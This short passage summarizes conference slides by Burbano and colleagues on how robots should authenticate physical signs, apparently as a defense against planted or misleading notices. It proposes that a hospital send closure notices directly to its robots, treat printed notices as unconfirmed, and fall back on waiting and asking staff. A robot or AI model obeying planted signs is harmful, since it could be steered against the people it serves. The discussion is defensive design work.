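In their conference slides, Burbano and colleagues add that a robot cannot rely on a fixed list of legitimate signs, because some signs move. Authentication should still be easier in a single building, where few people have the authority to close a corridor. A hospital could send official closure notices directly to its robots and have them treat every printed notice as unconfirmed. That would include a genuine warning that a nurse had just taped to a door, so the robots would need a safe response to unconfirmed notices, such as waiting and asking a member of staff.
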